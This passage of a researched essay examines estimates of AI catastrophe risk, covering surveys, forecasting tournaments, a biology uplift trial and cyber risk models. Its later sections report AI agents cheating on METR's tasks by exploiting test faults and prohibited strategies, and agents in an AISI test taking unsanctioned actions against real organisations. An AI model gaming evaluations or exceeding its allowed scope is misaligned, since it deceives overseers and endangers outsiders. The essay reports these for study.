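A dispute over *AI 2027* shows how much a forecast can depend on an assumption about structure. This 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors described how AI might become superhuman within a few years. A supporting model extrapolated the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. A critic who writes under the name titotal objected that this assumed acceleration had little evidence behind it and largely determined the result.

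The arithmetic supports the second point. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the second takes 5.4 months, the third takes 4.9, and the total approaches 60 months without ever exceeding it. On this curve, AI systems can complete tasks of any length within five years, whether they start with one-minute tasks or one-hour tasks. The starting point affects only when, within those five years, they reach a particular level. Someone who varied only the inputs, and not the shape of the curve, could therefore get a narrow range of dates that are all wrong.

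The simple climate formula has a similar flaw when the feedback parameter is near zero, but evidence from the last ice age limits the high values for climate sensitivity. For AI progress, several curves can fit a few years of results and then diverge sharply. The *AI 2027* team accepted some of titotal's criticisms but not others. Cowen called the critique excellent and argued that the team should have submitted the work to a journal, where reviewers could have raised such problems before publication.

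### Which of these answer Cowen

Cowen asked for a model whose assumptions people can examine, and for a test of that model against data. Carlsmith's report had provided such a model two years before Cowen said that not a single model existed. It may not be what he had in mind, because multiplying six judgements does not describe how a catastrophe would unfold. The MTAIR model makes the assumptions easier to examine and change, and Bates shows how widely opinions about them differ. Neither is a test against data, because the results depend only on what people already believed.

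Other attempts describe a process without data to support it. One person who replied to the forum post about Cowen's challenge had built a small simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. That person reported that Cowen agreed the model was cool but not actual evidence. Economists have also written formal models. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) analyses scenarios ranging from human extinction to extraordinary abundance, but describes their probabilities as highly uncertain.

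The *AI 2027* timelines model comes closer to passing Cowen's test, because it gives dates for something researchers can measure. But correct dates would mainly support Carlsmith's first premise, and would provide little evidence about whether people can align the systems or recover from a failure. Some newer risk models use test results from AI systems to estimate other steps.

In another reply to the forum post, a commenter rejected the challenge itself, arguing that so little is known about where the technology will lead that any mathematical model would only give the appearance of knowledge. This is a reasonable objection to precise numbers, but it does not favour low ones over high ones. Cowen did not claim otherwise in the interview, where he said that no idea should be dismissed.

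Parts of Carlsmith's argument can be tested before 2070. He expects that before any large failure there will be smaller ones, in which systems steal money or take control of infrastructure and people then contain them. How often these failures happen, and whether they become rarer after people try to correct them, would be direct evidence on the third and fourth premises. The fifth is harder to test, because containing one failure doesn't show that people could contain others.

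## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI catastrophe

Carlsmith's 5% is one person's estimate, and only a few reviewers put their own numbers into his argument. Surveys collect probabilities from hundreds or thousands of people, usually without the steps behind them. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, runs the longest series of these surveys. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals.

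### What AI researchers answer

In both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). The question specified no time frame, and respondents could decide which outcomes short of extinction counted as extremely bad.

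*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents and several versions of the question. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the version, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

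Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

Wording had a larger effect on a question closer to the researchers' own work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. For every occupation becoming fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job. If researchers' forecasts about their own technology depend so heavily on the question, a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys of catastrophic risk means little.

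AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median probability given for extinction or severe disempowerment was 10%, the figure Hanania cites. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers. A quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and Hanania concludes from this spread that the field cannot agree on anything.

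The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by less than two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their minds. The answers were also 21 months old when published, and they don't reflect how researchers reacted to the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, and about 10% in 2024. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had ignored the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility of a bias towards alarm. Grace answers such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and thinks misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is, partly because the project described its 2022 survey too briefly.

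As a rough illustration of how much non-response could matter, suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. They made up about half of the respondents in 2024, so they would be about a third of the researchers contacted. The median for the whole group would then be between 1 and 10%, which is substantially lower but still a reason for concern.

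Who is asked can matter far more. When the organisers of an event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience a similar question, the median answer was in the 40 to 60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap from the researchers' 5% partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to changes in the question and two years of AI progress between the two surveys.

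Some surveys measure researchers' views on what should happen rather than their probability estimates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most capable systems. A researcher can hold that view without assigning a probability to AI catastrophe.

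### Months of debate in the 2022 tournament

A forecasting tournament might give better estimates than a questionnaire, which captures a first reaction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and world events.

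One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The organisers counted it as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the spread of answers:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
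| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The median estimates of AI experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of eight. The upper-quartile estimate among AI experts is at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters.

The participants explained their forecasts, discussed them in teams and could earn money for persuading others. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that "few minds were changed". Some participants later complained that few of their teammates joined the discussion, and that the tournament covered too many subjects for anyone to examine AI closely. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations and found that forecasters were mostly speculating about how a disaster might happen, as anyone else might, without quantitative models.

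The organisers also surveyed the general public, whose median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one wording of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. Wording probably affects specialists less, but people have little practice in telling very small probabilities apart.

### Sceptics paired with the concerned

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 specialists who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for a study of AI alone. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the gap does not measure how divided experts are in general.

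The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. A good crux would let the two sides agree in advance on what evidence should bring them closer together.

Cruxes of this kind are hard to find for someone who starts at 0.12%, because she cannot name in advance a likely event that would change her estimate much. A consistent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A sceptic at 0.12% can therefore give at most a 1.2% chance (0.12 / 10) that new evidence will raise her estimate to 10%. Someone at 20% can consistently expect an even chance of moving to 10% or 30%.

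Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. If so, more debate about AI will not settle those disagreements.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. That is more than 800 million deaths, but far short of extinction. Engineered diseases, autonomous weapons and a nuclear war that AI helped to start would count. A loss of control over AI that killed nobody would not count.

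The 2022 tournament had asked about deaths on the same scale. The medians were:

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

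The 2026 forecasts that don't assume a speed of AI progress come from insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Those that do come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

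Superforecasters' estimates for 2100 barely changed in four years of fast AI progress. Their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, although less time remained. The experts' median for 2100 fell by more than half, but this may only be because the two panels had different members.

The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters thought serious accidents more likely than the experts did, but a global catastrophe less likely. They seem to think that a disaster is likely but will stay limited. Some forecasters argued explicitly that early disasters would prompt protective measures before deaths reached 10% of the population. In Carlsmith's terms, they would be more optimistic about his fifth premise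 than about his fourth.

Estimates also depend on what a study calls a catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* set the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The 272 experts consulted for the MIT study gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. They rated the risks anonymously in three rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's reasoning between rounds.

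The estimate of 10% or more is for a disaster several hundred times smaller than the one to which the panel gave a 0.3% chance by 2030, so the two figures are not necessarily incompatible. The panel's forecasts for the smaller disaster are a closer match. Its members gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. Multiplying this by the experts' 62% gives about 16% by 2031.

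In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) put the question about deaths to four leading AI models. Their median forecast was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, with the last two more than twice the experts' figures. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. In July 2026, an AI model had matched superforecasters on the Institute's own forecasting benchmark. However, the models' training data probably includes many of these surveys and arguments, so their forecasts are not an independent check on them.

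### What averaging can repair

With estimates so far apart, it is tempting to average them. When many people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, and the average often comes close. This works to the extent that their errors are independent. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of N people is

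σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) / N]

The second term shrinks as more people take part, but the first does not. If respondents' errors had a correlation of only 0.2, the 1,489 answers to the 2024 survey would be about as informative as five independent ones. Researchers who read the same papers and use the same systems could easily share that much error. Narayanan and Kapoor object to combining AI risk forecasts for this reason.

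The average also depends on which kind of mean is used. The arithmetic mean of the 2023 study's two figures, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference as equally large at any level, is about 1.5%. Forecasters use both, and for probabilities this far apart, the choice affects the result more than most evidence would.

A single figure also leaves out how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. That calculation covers all the panel's questions, and most of them are about ordinary AI progress, for which there is much more data than for catastrophes.

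### The record on near-term AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were equally accurate overall on the 2022 tournament questions resolved by mid-2025. These were 38 of the 172 questions, and they covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. This result gives no reason to favor either the experts' 3% estimate for extinction or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

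Experts have tended to underestimate progress in AI. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the later panel how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, though later sets may be harder. The Institute found that experts in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated benchmark progress.

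This error matters because estimates of catastrophe depend on how fast AI progresses. In the 2026 panel, the median expert's estimate for 2100 was 5% overall and 10% if progress is rapid. Experts who became convinced that progress would be rapid would therefore roughly double their estimates, if they kept to their conditional forecasts. Superforecasters' estimates also roughly doubled under that assumption. Correcting a mistake about speed would therefore raise both groups' estimates but leave the ratio between them about the same.

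None of the questions with known answers is about whether people can control very capable systems or recover from failures. A forecaster who underestimated how quickly AI programming scores would rise could be too pessimistic about safety research or too optimistic about governments.

### Why a good record says little about rare events

A longer record would not necessarily help. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so he gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. G greatly exaggerates rare dangers, and the question is how long it would take to detect this from his scores.

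The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. The Brier rule uses the squared difference between his forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that F and G forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

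F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, so F's advantage on the logarithmic rule averages about 0.000025 per forecast, while luck in which events occur gives single scores a standard deviation of 0.5. With these values, it would take about two billion forecasts to tell F and G apart. The Brier rule would require about two trillion, so Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are, if anything, too low.

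Most of the difficulty, though, comes from having F and G forecast different events. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions, so F and G would tie on every event with a probability above 1%, and luck on those events would cancel out. About 100,000 to 150,000 shared forecasts would then be enough. Only 1,000 to 1,500 of these would concern events less likely than 1%, and a tournament could ask about those alone, which is still a large number of questions but a feasible one.

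A forecaster's tendency to exaggerate rare risks can be detected for dangers that recur. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, that is evidence that his forecasts are too high, because the chance of that would be about 5% if they were right (0.99³⁰⁰). Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that the tendency is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong for such dangers.

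Their conclusion holds for extinction by AI because extinction can happen only once. An observer would need about 100 worlds facing the same danger to tell the experts' 3% from the superforecasters' 0.38%. The chance that all 100 survived would be 5% if the risk were 3%, and 68% if it were 0.38%. Testing forecasters on other rare events would help only if skill at judging wars or epidemics carried over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it would, just as they would not believe an unsupported prediction of an alien landing from someone with an excellent record on elections.

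They also argue that scoring encourages people to exaggerate. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so if she is unsure of a small probability, it may seem safer to report the high end of her range. But she gets the best score on average by reporting the mean of that range. If she thinks 0.1% and 1% are equally plausible, she should report 0.55%. This is closer to 1% in relative terms, but it is also the probability she should give if nobody were scoring her.

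Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, had worked as well as ordinary scoring for some questions about Covid-19 policies. It assumes that people who think harder get closer to the truth, and that participants have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first assumption for AI risk because there is so little evidence. They think the second may now fail too, because future participants can look up the published medians.

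Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project, and considers it extremely valuable. In a 2026 repost of the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, he and Kapoor object only to forecasts of existential risk, which they find no more rigorous than in 2024.

### Selection and unfamiliarity

Forecasts that aren't scored may keep whatever bias people start with. Narayanan and Kapoor think this bias makes the estimates too high. People often go into AI research because they believe the technology can change the world, which also gives them reason to take its dangers seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that stating a high p(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment.

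They suspect a similar bias among forecasters, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk. The 2022 tournament gives more reason to suspect this bias among the experts. About 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the experts gave much higher estimates of AI risk. These percentages don't show whether the meetings made people more worried or whether people who had studied the risk and found it serious sought out others who agreed.

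Other critics expect the estimates to be too low because many forecasters hardly know the subject. Some participants in 2022 may never have encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and they had to consider them alongside dozens of other questions. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on questions about the next few months or years, a timescale on which dramatic change is rare and skepticism about strange predictions is usually right. That skepticism would mislead them if AI did bring something new. The experts' repeated underestimates of AI progress show that specialists can make this kind of mistake too.

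But unfamiliarity cannot explain the whole gap. The sceptics in the 2023 study focused on AI and worked with people who could explain the case for concern, yet deep disagreements remained. Selection cannot explain all of it either, because the quarter of researchers who gave 1% or less in the 2024 survey had also chosen to work on AI.

Some optimists may give low estimates because they expect governments to restrict dangerous AI, as a reader of Hanania's essay pointed out, rather than out of bias or ignorance. In the 2026 panel, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block or limit the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Citing a low estimate of catastrophe as a reason not to regulate AI may therefore be a mistake, since the estimate may already assume some regulation.

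## Measurements of AI systems and the risk models built on them

The survey respondents gave probabilities without measuring anything. Researchers have begun to measure some of the things those probabilities depend on, such as how much AI helps an amateur in a laboratory and how often AI systems exceed their instructions. These results are mainly evidence about what the systems can do and how they behave, and much less about Carlsmith's fifth premise.

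### A laboratory trial with novices

Some people fear that AI will give untrained people the skills to make a dangerous virus. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, outperform experts on written biology tests, but these tests do not measure what a beginner can do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this.

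From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading LLMs, with the models' safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

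The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of the LLM group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. LLM users also got further through most of the intermediate steps. The researchers chose the pooled analysis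 after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome would have been with more successes.

Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. At 27%, about 21 people in the LLM group would have finished, but only four did. Experts have tended to underestimate AI's scores on benchmarks, but here they greatly overestimated what beginners would achieve with its help. The forecasts also implied that LLMs would make success 2.25 times as likely (27 / 12), and the trial does not rule this out, since 2.25 lies inside both of its intervals.

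Participants often struggled to get accurate answers from the models, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. More practised users or newer models might do better. The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and let participants work on the tasks separately. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

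### A time horizon that depends on the scoring

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. It sometimes exploited a fault in the test and sometimes used a strategy that the task prohibited. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. It gives 71 hours, with an interval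 from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

The scoring rule alone changes the estimate at least 24-fold. No rule is clearly right for estimating risk. A model that cheats on a task has not shown that it can do the task, but it may have been able to. Its skill at getting around restrictions is also relevant to whether people can control it. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

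### Unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs

A month later, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The models acted as agents, working on the challenge by themselves over many steps. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents went outside the test and took actions that targeted real people or organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused harm.

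| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall 8% depends on how many times AISI ran each model. The zero rate for the other five models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they averaged only about nine runs each. If runs are independent, a model that misbehaves in 28% of them has a 5% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

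The runs were not fully independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents used material that an earlier one had left online. Ten runs with incidents therefore provide less information about how often such behaviour starts than ten unrelated cases would.

The test conditions also made the behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

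AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. The incident shows that agents can act this way without anyone asking them to. Carlsmith expected small, contained failures to come before any large one. This incident is one such failure, but a single case cannot show whether they are becoming more common.

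### Ratings in words

AI companies mostly report danger as a level of capability. Their safety frameworks define thresholds, and a model that reaches one is supposed to get stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets a "Critical" threshold for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to improve AI systems. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach this threshold for self-improvement and could not fully automate AI research.

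METR could not base that verdict on its time-horizon estimate, which was too uncertain. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

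A reader can convert the IPCC's "likely" into a probability, but can't do the same with "Critical". A model below "Critical" could still add substantial risk because millions of people use it, while a model above the threshold could add little if the company controlled it tightly. The rating also has no equivalent of the IPCC's separate statement of confidence, although METR's explanation of its evidence partly serves that purpose.

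Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that companies using these thresholds do not measure risk itself, so they cannot know how much a safeguard reduces it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing shared thresholds for misuse on expected harm, the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

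### Risk assessment borrowed from nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, a method that became prominent in the Apollo space programme, to estimate the chance of an accident that no plant of the same design has ever had. They list the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core, find a failure rate for each component and combine the rates. If a cooling pump and its backup each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed, both will fail together once in a million times, as long as no single cause disables both.

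*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this calculation cannot be applied directly to AI. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system, unlike a pump, may also look for ways around the safety system and fail in a way that no one had listed. Having a copy of an AI model monitor the original may not provide an independent backup, because both could have the same flaw.

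Wisakanto and colleagues keep the method's chains of events but replace exact probabilities with broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper to the cybersecurity study, describes Wisakanto's formula as multiplying three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do.

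Bands show uncertainty that a single figure such as 5.1% does not, but when probabilities are multiplied, the widths of their bands multiply too. If assessors know each of the three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, the product could vary by a factor of 1,000, a range wide enough to include both the 20% and the 0.12% that the two sides gave in the 2023 study of AI risk.

### From a benchmark score to expected damage

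SaferAI, the organisation behind both Murray papers, has also calculated losses in dollars. It modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does.

For ransomware attacks on small companies by organised criminal groups, the calculation without AI is

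10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers started from scores on two benchmarks: Cybench, which uses puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. For each quantity, they asked what its value would be if attackers had an AI model able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The estimates below are for the best scores available in October 2025 and came from an LLM that simulated five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

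| Link in the chain | Without AI | With AI: most likely value (5 to 95% range) | Measured or judged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | – | 55% on Cybench, 12.5% on BountyBench | Measured |
| Hardest task the AI can solve | – | One task chosen from each benchmark | Judged from the scores |
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | Judged |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | Judged |
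| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4 to 15%) | Judged, with some data for the case without AI |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.7 million for recovery ($0.3 to 1.8 million), plus any ransom | Industry surveys without AI; effect of AI judged |
| Expected damage per year | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | Calculated from the rest |

Only the benchmark scores measure AI directly. Even inferring the hardest task a model can solve from its score requires judgement, because models solve tasks in different orders and BountyBench has no reliable ranking of tasks by difficulty. Data on crime are also poor. Criminals don't publish their failures, and the industry figures the researchers consulted for average ransom payments differed by a factor of about five.

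The two totals, $102 million and $103 million, are calculated differently, so the small gap between them doesn't show that AI adds almost nothing. The first is a product of best guesses, while the second is the peak of a lopsided distribution. Multiplying several uncertain quantities pulls the peak down and stretches the upper end, as spreading out Carlsmith's premises did. This probably also explains why AI seems to lower the chance of success. When the researchers compared averages instead of peaks, AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

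The choice of experts affected the results more than any measurement did. Nine human specialists also estimated the ransomware scenario, and they sometimes expected an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, although they were told in the prompt that it could do everything the weaker one could. The humans made odd judgements too, and one apparently overlooked the starting value and gave a figure a third as large.

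The researchers assumed that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not respond with new protections, which pushes the estimate up. Asking experts for typical damage may push it down, because they find it hard to allow for a rare attack that does enormous harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and they acknowledge that no verifiable data connect a benchmark score with any of the four quantities.

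That connection can be studied, at least in part. The biology trial tested the same kind of link, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with human participants in cybersecurity. Such experiments are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one with state hackers attacking real targets. They can also test only existing AI models, whereas SaferAI wanted to estimate the effect of future ones.

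The models are easier to test than a bare p(doom). If a model predicts that AI will increase a type of damage tenfold and losses stay flat, the forecast has failed and people can look for its faulty link. Murray and colleagues make this point, but say there are still too few data on harm caused with AI to validate the models this way.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies much the same chain to biological weapons, where the evidence is thinner still, and finds too little to support a numerical minimum for the threshold. Even if a larger trial established that LLMs make success on a laboratory task 1.4 times as likely, a risk model would still need estimates of how many people want to start an epidemic, how likely they are to obtain materials, and how many deaths they would cause if they succeeded. The number of people who want to start one may also depend on AI, since people may be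 more willing to try something that has become easier.

### From a rate under test to a catastrophe

Ransomware losses are a long way from human extinction. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes risk models as a way to connect a hazard, such as a dangerous ability, with the harm that eventually results. For a catastrophe caused by AI agents themselves, the simplest version of that connection would be

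expected catastrophes per year = n × r × h

where n is the number of tasks that agents carry out in a year, r is the share in which an agent takes a serious unsanctioned action, and h is the chance that such an action leads to catastrophe.

Companies can count n for the agents they run. AISI's 8% can't be used directly as r, because it comes from an unusually permissive test and the rate in ordinary use could be thousands of times lower. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a similar problem with tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. These tests weight every type of request equally, although some types are orders of magnitude more common in practice. Two models with equal scores can therefore pose very different risks. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks surveyed in the paper distinguish between more and less severe harm.

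A value for h is much harder to find. None of the 19 actions in AISI's test caused any known harm. If the actions had been independent, this result would still be compatible with an almost 15% chance of harm per action. The test also provides no evidence of how often harm would grow into a catastrophe.

Suppose, for illustration, that agents carry out a billion tasks a year and take a serious unsanctioned action in one of every 10,000, for a total of 100,000 such actions. If one such action in a billion leads to catastrophe, the annual risk is 0.01%. If one in ten million does, the risk is about 1%. A sample of 122 runs, or even 122,000, would be too small to distinguish these two rates.

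Aircraft engineers work with probabilities this small. According to Murray and colleagues, American regulators require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support a claim that a failure is this rare by combining the failure rates of parts they have tested separately, a step that Wisakanto and colleagues say AI lacks.

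The formula may also have the wrong structure. It treats each action as a separate chance of disaster, but a catastrophe might require many agents to act together, or one agent to act over a long time. AISI's agents had already begun to build on one another's work. If a catastrophe depends on agents acting together, h would rise with the number of agents, and a low rate of harm from single actions would be falsely reassuring.

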